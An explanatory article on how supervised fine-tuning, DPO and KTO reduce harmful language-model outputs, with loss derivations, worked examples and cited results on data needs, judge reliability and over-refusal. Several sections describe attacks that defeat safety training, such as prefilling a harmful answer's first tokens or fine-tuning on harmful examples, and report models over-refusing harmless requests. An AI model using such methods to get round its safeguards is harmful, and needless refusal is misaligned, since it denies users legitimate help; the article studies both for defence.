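# Supervised Fine-Tuning, DPO and KTO for Reducing Harmful Outputs: Data Needs, Stability and Safety Results

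## Harmful outputs, fine-tuning and the meaning of data efficiency

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) are methods for further training a language model on example answers. Developers use them, among other purposes, to make a model produce less harmful text, such as instructions for a crime, encouragement of self-harm or abuse aimed at an ethnic group. SFT uses answers worth copying, DPO uses pairs of answers with the better one marked, and KTO uses single answers, each marked good or bad. The choice of method therefore determines what data a developer has to collect and much of the cost.

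### From base model to assistant

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its first and longest stage of training, called pre-training, teaches it to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, as if writing an exam paper. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes instruction tuning as training the base model on instructions paired with example answers, so that it learns to respond to requests.

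That process doesn't teach the model which requests to refuse. The pre-training text contains plenty of material about poisons, burglary and racism, and instruction tuning makes the model better at supplying whatever a prompt asks for. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that several popular open models with only general instruction tuning complied with malicious requests, often convincingly. They argue that the better a model follows instructions, the easier it is to extract harmful content from it. Some open models partly avoided this problem by accident, because their developers had trained them on users' saved conversations with ChatGPT and they learned to refuse from its replies.

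Fine-tuning is any further training of this kind on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it affects every later conversation, whereas an instruction in the prompt works only while it is in the prompt. Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, a common setting, LoRA trains two thin matrices that together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many, and multiply to give a matrix of the full size. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods of this family often match or beat full fine-tuning on data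 sets of fewer than 100,000 examples.

The starting model matters when comparing results. A model already tuned for safety has less harmful behavior to remove than a base model, and the effects of that tuning mix with those of the new data. Kim and Kim (2026) therefore ran the safety experiments in *Refuse without Refusal* on base models.

### One prompt, three training records

Take the prompt "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?" Each method needs a different record for it.

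| Method | What one record holds | Example for this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The prompt and one safe answer | "I can't help with entering someone else's home. If you think your neighbour is hurt, call the emergency services." |
| DPO | The prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer | Chosen: the safe answer above. Rejected: "Try the back door first, since the lock there is usually weaker…" |
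| KTO | The prompt, one answer and a label | "Try the back door first, since the lock there is usually weaker…" Label: undesirable |

SFT makes the given answer more probable, token by token. Its training data contains no examples of answers to avoid. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It was a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate network to predict people's preferences and then train the language model against its scores. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed the need for pairs. Their method makes a single answer more or less probable according to its label. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh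 gains and losses.

Researchers who have preference pairs can run all three methods on the same material, because pairs can be converted into the formats that SFT and KTO use. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the manual for a widely used training library, lists the possible conversions. A developer can drop the rejected answer from a pair to get an SFT record, or split the pair into two labelled answers for KTO. Labelled answers that were collected singly cannot be turned into pairs, because there is no second answer to match each one with, so researchers who have only these must collect more data to run DPO.

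Splitting pairs can label harmful answers as desirable, because the chosen answer in a pair is only better than its partner. If both answers to the burglary prompt explain how to force a lock and one adds a warning, the pair correctly records that the answer with the warning is preferable, but splitting it labels a burglary guide "desirable". Ethayarajh and colleagues split their pairs this way and call the assumption behind it naive.

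### Measuring how far a model has moved

During training, DPO and KTO compare the model with a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* uses that copy unless the developer supplies a different one.

Suppose, unrealistically, that a model has only two possible answers to the burglary prompt, a refusal and a guide. The reference model refuses with probability 0.4 and writes the guide with probability 0.6. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The log-ratio of an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For the refusal this is ln(0.9/0.4), or about 0.81, and for the guide it is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.79. The log-ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. Both methods use it as an implied reward, a score for how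 strongly the trained model has come to favour the answer.

KL divergence summarises the movement across all answers as the average log-ratio, weighted by how often the trained model gives each answer. Here it is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × (−1.79), or about 0.55. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. Developers want to limit it because a model that drifts too far can end up giving only a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues give this risk as a reason for the constraint. In DPO and KTO, a setting called beta scales the log-ratio, and a higher beta generally keeps the model closer to its reference. Ordinary SFT has no reference model and no such constraint.

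### Three measures, and why one is not enough

Studies of harmful output rely on three rates. The harmful response rate is the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses to answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses to answer. The figures below are invented.

| Model's behaviour | Harmful response rate | Refusal rate | Over-refusal |
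|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses whenever a prompt contains an alarming word | 20% | 75% | 30% |
| Often gives safe advice where others refuse | 3% | 35% | 2% |

The model that refuses everything has perfect scores in the first two columns but is useless. The last model is the best of the four, even though its refusal rate looks poor. The first two columns don't have to add up to 100%, because an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful.

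OpenAI has built a training method around that middle ground, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). It judges the safety of the answer itself and scores helpfulness separately, so a model can earn credit for general guidance that leaves out the dangerous detail. The paper gives an example in which sorting prompts into "answer" and "refuse" failed. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave the electrical figures needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request used neutral technical language. It refused a blunter request for the same figures, so a test set containing only blunt requests would have missed the failure.

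Over-refusal typically happens when a harmless prompt shares words with a dangerous one. Bianchi and colleagues give the example "How can I kill weeds?", which a model with too much safety training may reject. Kim and Kim show a model that refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon after refusing to explain how to blow up a house.

Real models show most of the combinations in the invented table. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and answered 0.30% of toxic ones harmfully. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but answered 29.71% of toxic ones harmfully. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata-7B, a model for Indian users, did badly on both (40.70% and 11.70%). Across the models, the two rates had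 almost no correlation (−0.03).

With only 21 models, the audit could have missed a moderate correlation. Because it compares finished models from different makers, it also does not show that one can add safety training to a given model without raising its over-refusal, and Bianchi and colleagues found that large amounts of safety data did raise it. The audit does establish that neither rate can substitute for the other. The over-refusal rate also depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. Airavata's rate was 40.70% on OR-Bench but 1.56% on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs safe prompts with similarly worded unsafe ones.

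### How the scoring works

A single evaluation can produce thousands of answers, so researchers seldom read them all. Some search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which takes the least computation. Others use a classifier, a smaller model trained to score text for harmfulness, or a judge model, a general-purpose language model that returns a verdict based on the prompt, the answer and a set of criteria.

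These scorers disagree a lot about harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight of them to the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models had given under an automated attack. The scorers rated between 1.9% and 7.7% of the answers as harmful, compared with about 4.6% according to human labels. All eight agreed that 918 of the answers were not successes, but the other 122 included 39 of the 48 answers that the human labels counted as harmful. The rate also depended on the cutoff. On one judge's scale from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

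OpenAI's moderation tool performed worst in that comparison, missing 35 of the 48 harmful answers and flagging 45 that were not harmful. Bianchi and colleagues had used a 2023 version of the same tool as one of their two automatic scorers. The other was a harmfulness classifier they trained themselves, which they warn often misclassified helpful answers as harmful. They also compared answers manually, which makes their overall finding more reliable than it would be with either automatic score alone.

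Refusals are much easier to score than harmful answers. Across the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the scores from their two judge models had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful answers. On the same Llama-3.1-8B responses, one judge found a harmful response rate of 0.11% and the other found 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly on answers that open with a disclaimer and then help a little.

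Judge models agreed well with human labels in one study and poorly in another. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) asked one judge model separately whether each response declined the request and whether it gave usable harmful content. On 185 responses, the judge agreed closely with a human annotator about harm (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A keyword detector on the same project missed most of the unsafe answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-verified samples and found that judges were on average barely better than chance at scoring adversarial attacks and overstated the attacks' success. The results probably differ because attacks produce odd, half-compliant text unlike the answers on which developers usually validate their judges.

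Rates for two training methods are therefore far more comparable when they come from one study with one judge than when they come from different studies. A shared judge can still favour one method, however. For example, a scorer that looks for stock phrases will favour a method that teaches stock refusals over one that teaches gentle redirection.

### Three senses of data efficiency

One method may be called more "data-efficient" than another because it needs fewer examples for a given result, because its examples cost less, or because it can use a larger share of the available data. The methods can rank differently on these three measures.

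A hypothetical company wants to bring its chatbot's harmful response rate below 5%. It has logged 5,000 answers to risky prompts, one per prompt, and its moderators have marked 600 safe and 4,400 unsafe. A newly written safe answer costs $15. Obtaining a second answer to a logged prompt and having someone compare the two costs $4. All the figures, including the number of examples each method needs, are invented.

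| | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | 1,000 safe answers | 800 pairs | 4,000 labelled answers |
| Share of the log usable as it stands | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Further spending | $6,000 | $3,200 | $0 |

DPO needs the fewest examples, but it can't use any of the log without further work. KTO needs five times as many examples but adds no cost, because the labels already exist. Without the log, the ranking by cost changes. If a new label costs $2 and a new comparison still costs $4, KTO's 4,000 labels cost $8,000, compared with $3,200 for DPO's pairs and $15,000 for SFT.

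Example counts can also mislead, because a DPO example contains two answers and a KTO example contains one. When Ethayarajh and colleagues split their preference pairs, *n* DPO examples became 2*n* KTO examples with the same text. A study that gives both methods "1,000 examples" may therefore have given DPO twice as much text.

The arguments for DPO and KTO both began with how hard data is to collect. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that good-or-bad labels are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preference pairs. Neither argument establishes how many examples a method needs, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expected to make up for KTO's weaker signal with more data.

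*Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) describes a project that chose KTO over DPO because preference pairs in Korean were costly and hard to collect. The developers presumed that quality would be comparable. Their first attempts at tuning KTO's settings made the model noticeably more toxic, and they needed several rounds of adjustment, which added costs that a count of labels does not include.

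## Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers

To use SFT for safety, a developer pairs harmful prompts with safe answers, mixes these pairs with ordinary instructions and answers, and trains the model to reproduce all the answers.

### The loss and one training step

For a prompt x and a safe answer consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

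Each term uses the probability the model gives to the next token of the safe answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The loss is zero if all these probabilities are 1, and it grows as they fall. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines the loss for safety training as the average of this sum over general and safety examples together, so the same formula applies to a cake recipe and a refusal to explain burglary.

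To choose a token, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability.

Suppose that an answer to the burglary prompt can open in only three ways: "Sorry" (probability 0.2), "Try" (0.5) or "Well" (0.3). The safe answer opens with "Sorry". A step of size 1 raises the score of "Sorry" by 0.8 and lowers the other two by 0.5 and 0.3, and the probabilities become 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. (Real training changes the weights, which move the scores indirectly, and it takes much smaller steps.)

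"Try", the first word of the burglary guide, and "Well", which could have opened a good answer, both became less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The training record doesn't mark either word as bad. The safe answer also never contains "Try the back door", so the step doesn't directly train what the model would write after those words.

This simplicity makes training stable. The target never changes, and the gradient on the correct token's logit shrinks as the model learns it, falling to 0.02 in magnitude when the token's probability reaches 0.98. The loss can't go below zero, and there is no rejected answer whose probability training would keep lowering.

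Refusals are also quick to learn, because they nearly all start the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 330 harmful instructions and found that 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Base models can already complete a refusal that has been started for them. The base version of Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the same instructions harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Training therefore achieves most of what these tests can measure once it makes a refusal's first few words likely.

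### A few hundred examples

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues measured how many safe answers it takes to reduce harmful outputs, using models that are now several generations old. They drew 2,000 questions at random from a collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote safe answers, mostly refusals, and the researchers reviewed the answers by hand. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca data set, and trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures with LoRA.

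When trained without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. The paper summarizes the amount needed as 3%, or about 600 safety examples added to 20,000 training examples. The three models behaved similarly, and their general ability changed little. On a test of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.16% without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

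Training on the 2,000 examples caused over-refusal, with the model giving overly cautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few harmless prompts containing alarming words. This is consistent with how the loss works, because if every training prompt containing "kill" is answered with "Sorry", the model can lower its loss by linking the two.

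The 3% figure applies to plain requests, since the study did not test disguised ones. It also depends on how the safety examples are worded, because the trained model complied with harmful instructions more often when the examples were questions ("How do I break into a house?") than when they were instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The study did not establish whether larger models need more examples or fewer.

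In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) measured the curve in more detail. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus examples from the same safety collection, and compared random safety examples with chosen ones. They first tested four kinds of example, 50 at a time: refusals of harmful requests, safe but compliant answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary answers. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most, and the chosen sets below contain only these, spread evenly over the categories of harm. The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and attack success is the share of deliberately disguised harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer.

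| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, chosen | Attack success, random | Attack success, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With no safety examples, the harm score was 2.37 and attack success was about 58%. Most of the improvement came from the first 250 examples, while over-refusal kept rising as the researchers added more. Choosing the examples instead of sampling them at random helped modestly. By linear interpolation between the measured points, 150 chosen examples did about as well as 205 random ones on both measures, and by 500 examples the difference had nearly disappeared. The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% additional data,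 which looks like a decimal-point error, because in the results a drop of that size takes 100 examples, or 0.5% of 20,000.

### When the wrong examples make things worse

Many developers take a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it for a narrow task. This can weaken its refusals even if the task data are harmless. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how well a few safety examples prevent this. They fine-tuned three such models on seven tasks, including arithmetic, medical questions and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 per task. The safety examples came from the public collections BeaverTails and Aegis. The table gives attack success averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful prompts.

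| Training data | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Task + random BeaverTails | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| Task + chosen BeaverTails | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Task + random Aegis | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Task + chosen Aegis | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Using random examples from BeaverTails left all three models less safe than using no safety examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy data. SFT trains a model to reproduce whatever answer the record contains, including an unsafe one mislabelled as safe. For Llama3, random Aegis examples beat the best selection from BeaverTails, so the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of examples within it.

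DataRx selects examples by comparing the supplied safe answer with the model's own answer. It uses the model's internal activations to estimate how strongly each answer resembles a refusal, and keeps the examples where the two estimates differ most. The rationale is that a model learns little from being trained to refuse what it already refuses. In a simpler experiment that supports this, the researchers split harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on the prompts the model had answered led to lower attack success than training on those it had refused.

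However, much of the gain on BeaverTails comes from DataRx selecting only from refusals of harmful requests. Pham and colleagues' category-balanced selection applies the same filter, and it had already brought Llama3 down from 59.2% to 27.9%, about two-thirds of the total improvement. When the researchers varied the amount of safety data, better safety generally came with more over-refusal.

### Reasoning models and stated reasons

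Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found that many of them identify a request as harmful in their reasoning but still comply. The researchers trained a small classifier to estimate the probability of refusal from a model's activations at each token. In poorly aligned models the estimate stayed high for most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

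From 40,000 examples in WildJailbreak, a public set of plain and disguised harmful prompts, they selected the 700 with the largest such drops and used them to fine-tune two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Attack success on WildJailbreak prompts fell from 38% to 6% in the first model and from 19% to 6% in the second. Training on all 40,000 examples lowered it to 1% and 2%. The 700 examples did less damage to general ability. The first model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 45.4% to 44.7%, compared with 42.9% after training on the full set.

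Training on 1.75% of the data removed most of the harm, but the resulting model still gave several times as many harmful answers as the one trained on all the data. The main comparison doesn't include a set of 700 random examples, so it can't show how much of the result is due to the selection. Since WildJailbreak already existed, the selection mostly saved training time. But the score depends only on the prompt and the model's own reasoning, so a developer could in principle use it to choose which prompts to pay someone to answer.

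Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, report that as few as 10 examples can make a reasoning model refuse effectively. They take this as a sign that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. Their larger experiments show that stable training can still do a lot of damage. Plain SFT on a set of short, fixed refusals raised a 7B model's average safety on three tests from 38.3% to 99.5%, but cut its average accuracy on reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. After training on another safety set, the model scored 98.4% on the same three safety tests but gave harmful answers to 40% of the prompts in a fourth.

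Stating a reason can also improve the refusals of ordinary models. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 base models on 1,800 general examples and 200 safety examples. The safety answers were plain refusals in one version, and in the other they first explained what the user was asking for. The plain version of LLaMA-2-70B answered 64% of harmless XSTest prompts, and the version with reasons written by GPT-4 answered 96%. Both complied with none of the harmful XSTest prompts and 1% of a second harmful set. Reasons the models wrote themselves worked less well. In Gemma-2-9B, they raised compliance with the two harmful sets from 4% to 7% and from 7% to 10%.

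Si and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples that included a reason. When none included one, LLaMA-2-7B refused to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). When half did, it first advised against doing so, then gave muddled help. When all did, it explained the request and answered it. The number of safety examples stayed the same, so the over-refusal came from the content of the answers.

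### A few tokens deep

The main objection to this kind of training is that it changes little beyond the start of an answer. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose the opening has probability 0.5 and the rest 0.9, so the harmful answer has probability 0.45. If training cuts the opening's probability to 0.001 and leaves the rest unchanged, the total falls to 0.0009 and the model looks safe, but anyone who can supply the opening still gets the rest with probability 0.9.

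Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base versions of each model was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. They then started the model's answer themselves, which anyone running an open model can do. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered none of the test instructions harmfully on its own, but it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

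Part of the cause is the data. Nobody writes a training example in which an assistant gives the first step of a bomb recipe and then declines to continue, so SFT never shows the model how to recover. The gradient also contributes. After "I apologize, but I", the word "cannot" is already probable and its gradient is close to zero, so nearly all of the learning happens at the first tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this argument for both SFT and DPO. It shows that the first update leaves later positions close to the base model, which keeps the following updates small there too. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also describes the later positions as undertrained. Preference pairs therefore don't solve the problem by themselves, and the chat model that Qi and colleagues tested had gone through preference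 training as well as SFT.

To fix this, they created the missing examples as 256 records, each with a harmful prompt, a harmful answer and a refusal. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on these records alongside ordinary instructions. Half of the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. The other half, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, as if it had already written them, and trained it to break off and refuse.

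| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised text added to the prompt | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Helpfulness fell slightly, with the judge preferring the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The model had already had extensive safety training, so the figure of 256 examples does not apply to a base model. Still, the result shows that a small data set can produce a deeper change if its examples contain the right situation.

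Later designs move the decision to refuse away from the first token. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The effect of safety training is then spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls genuinely deep alignment an open challenge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and does not establish that safety training affects only style.

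### Cheap to learn and easy to lose

A change to the first few tokens takes few examples to learn or undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Harmless data can also raise the rate, though by less. Training the model to summarise conversations raised it to 23.4%. Gemma's rate barely changed on that task (1.8% to 2.0%), so fine-tuning on harmless data does not always weaken safety.

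To test whether the first tokens were responsible, the researchers changed the loss to strongly limit shifts in the probabilities of the first five tokens and only weakly limit later shifts. Attack success after training on harmful examples was then 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary SFT. After training on the summarising task it was 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good as under ordinary SFT. This is stronger evidence than the KL measurements because it shows that protecting the first few tokens preserves most of the safety behaviour.

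Very little data can also restore lost refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful examples, which raised attack success to between 95% and 99%. They then trained each model for ten passes on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a two-sentence refusal. The rate fell to 0% in Llama3-8B, 16.4% in Mistral-7B and 10.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. Before either round of fine-tuning, the rates were 1.5%, 23.6% and 12.1%. They attribute the recovery to the gradient updates that restore safety, which lie in a few directions nearly opposite to those of the harmful updates.

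The single example restored Mistral and Qwen only to slightly below their starting rates, so it mostly recovered safety that earlier training had built with far more data. The researchers also picked it from 256 candidates, using the original safe model as a guide. The main utility tests covered task performance and general ability but not over-refusal. A developer who fine-tunes one model for many customers needs the first few hundred safety examples plus a smaller repair after every later round of training.

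## Direct Preference Optimization: learning from pairs of answers

DPO trains the model towards the refusal and, unlike SFT, directly against the burglary guide. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the objective already used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The derivation shows why DPO needs pairs and how it can go wrong.

### From a reward to a loss

Let r(x, y) be a reward, a number for how good answer y is as a reply to prompt x. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and p_ref(y | x) for the reference model's probability. The aim is to find the model that maximises

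average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

where the average runs over the answers the model itself gives.

This problem has an exact solution. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio, so the quantity to maximise is the average of r(x, y) − β ln[p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]. Now reweight the reference model's answers according to their rewards:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

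Z(x) is the sum of p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of p*, the objective is β ln Z(x) − β KL(p ‖ p*). Training can't change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is p*.

The earlier reference model gives the refusal a probability of 0.4 and the guide 0.6. If the refusal has a reward of 1, the guide has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5, the refusal's weight becomes 0.4 × e² = 2.96 and the guide's stays at 0.6. Their sum, Z(x), is 3.56, so the best model refuses with probability 0.83. With β at 2, the best model would refuse with probability only 0.52.

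For a real model nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum covers every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by rearranging the formula to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β ln[p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The reward is β times the log-ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In the example, β times the log-ratio is 0.37 for the refusal and −0.63 for the guide. Adding the constant, 0.63, gives back the rewards of 1 and 0.

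Finally, DPO assumes that people choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. In this model, the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if the reward for y₁ is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. When both answers reply to the same prompt, β ln Z(x) appears in both rewards, so it cancels in the difference. If the prompts were different, the two constants would differ and would have to be computed. DPO therefore needs two answers to each prompt, whereas KTO compares a single answer with an estimated reference point.

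Writing y⁺ for the chosen answer, y⁻ for the rejected one and L(y) for an answer's log-ratio, the loss for one pair is

loss = −ln σ(β[L(y⁺) − L(y⁻)])

The expression inside σ is the margin, which measures how strongly the trained model favours the chosen answer. Minimising the loss makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry assumption.

The cancellation is a drawback for safety work. Rewards of 10 and 9 predict the same choices as rewards of −9 and −10, so the loss does not distinguish a pair of good answers from a pair of dangerous ones that are equally far apart in reward.

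### The weight on each pair

A training step moves the model's weights in the direction

β · σ(−margin) · [∇ ln p(y⁺ | x) − ∇ ln p(y⁻ | x)]

Here ∇ ln p(y | x) is the change in the weights that most quickly raises the log-probability of y. The bracket therefore combines a push towards the chosen answer with a push away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) sets the strength of both pushes according to how well the model already ranks the pair.

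| Margin | Loss | Weight σ(−margin) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.50. Pairs that the model comes to rank wrongly gain weight, and pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin end up with almost none. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the language model could degenerate. This is probably because the log of a probability has no lower limit, so without the weight, training would keep lowering the probability of the rejected answer indefinitely.

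In the original method, an SFT model generates both answers in each pair, people mark the better one, and the same model serves as the reference. If the pairs come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers, so that it resembles the source of the data.

They followed this advice with Pythia-2.8B, a small base model, and 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. DPO was the only computationally efficient method they tried whose answers beat the chosen answers in the data. GPT-4 compared the answers for helpfulness, so this result doesn't measure how often they were harmful, and evidence on harm came from later studies.

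### Two results with the same loss

The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose β is 0.1 and two training runs end as follows.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the chosen answer | +2 | −3 |
| Log-ratio of the rejected answer | −8 | −13 |
| Margin | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Probability of the chosen answer | 7.4 times higher | 20 times lower |
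| Probability of the rejected answer | about 3,000 times lower | about 440,000 times lower |

Run A did what a developer would want. Run B made the refusal 20 times less likely but has the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A developer who watches only the loss therefore cannot tell the runs apart. The probability lost in run B has gone to answers outside the pair, and the loss does not restrict what those answers contain.

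This fall in the chosen answer's probability while the loss improves is called likelihood displacement. It can happen because a language model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so a training step that changes one answer's score can also change others. At each position, the model produces an internal vector, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the token's own vector. If the model stored a separate score for every answer, each step would only raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's, so displacement would not happen.

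Suppose the possible answers to a question are "No", "Never" and "Yes", with the invented token vectors (2, 1), (2, 2) and (−2, −1). Their current probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The training pair prefers "No" to "Never", so a DPO step moves the internal vector along the difference between their token vectors, (2, 1) − (2, 2) = (0, −1). A step of that length changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +1. The new probabilities are 0.41 for "No", 0.08 for "Never" and 0.51 for "Yes". "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

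The update cancelled out what "No" and "Never" have in common, and that shared part was what made both answers negative. The more similar the two answers are, the less the update's direction reflects the chosen one.

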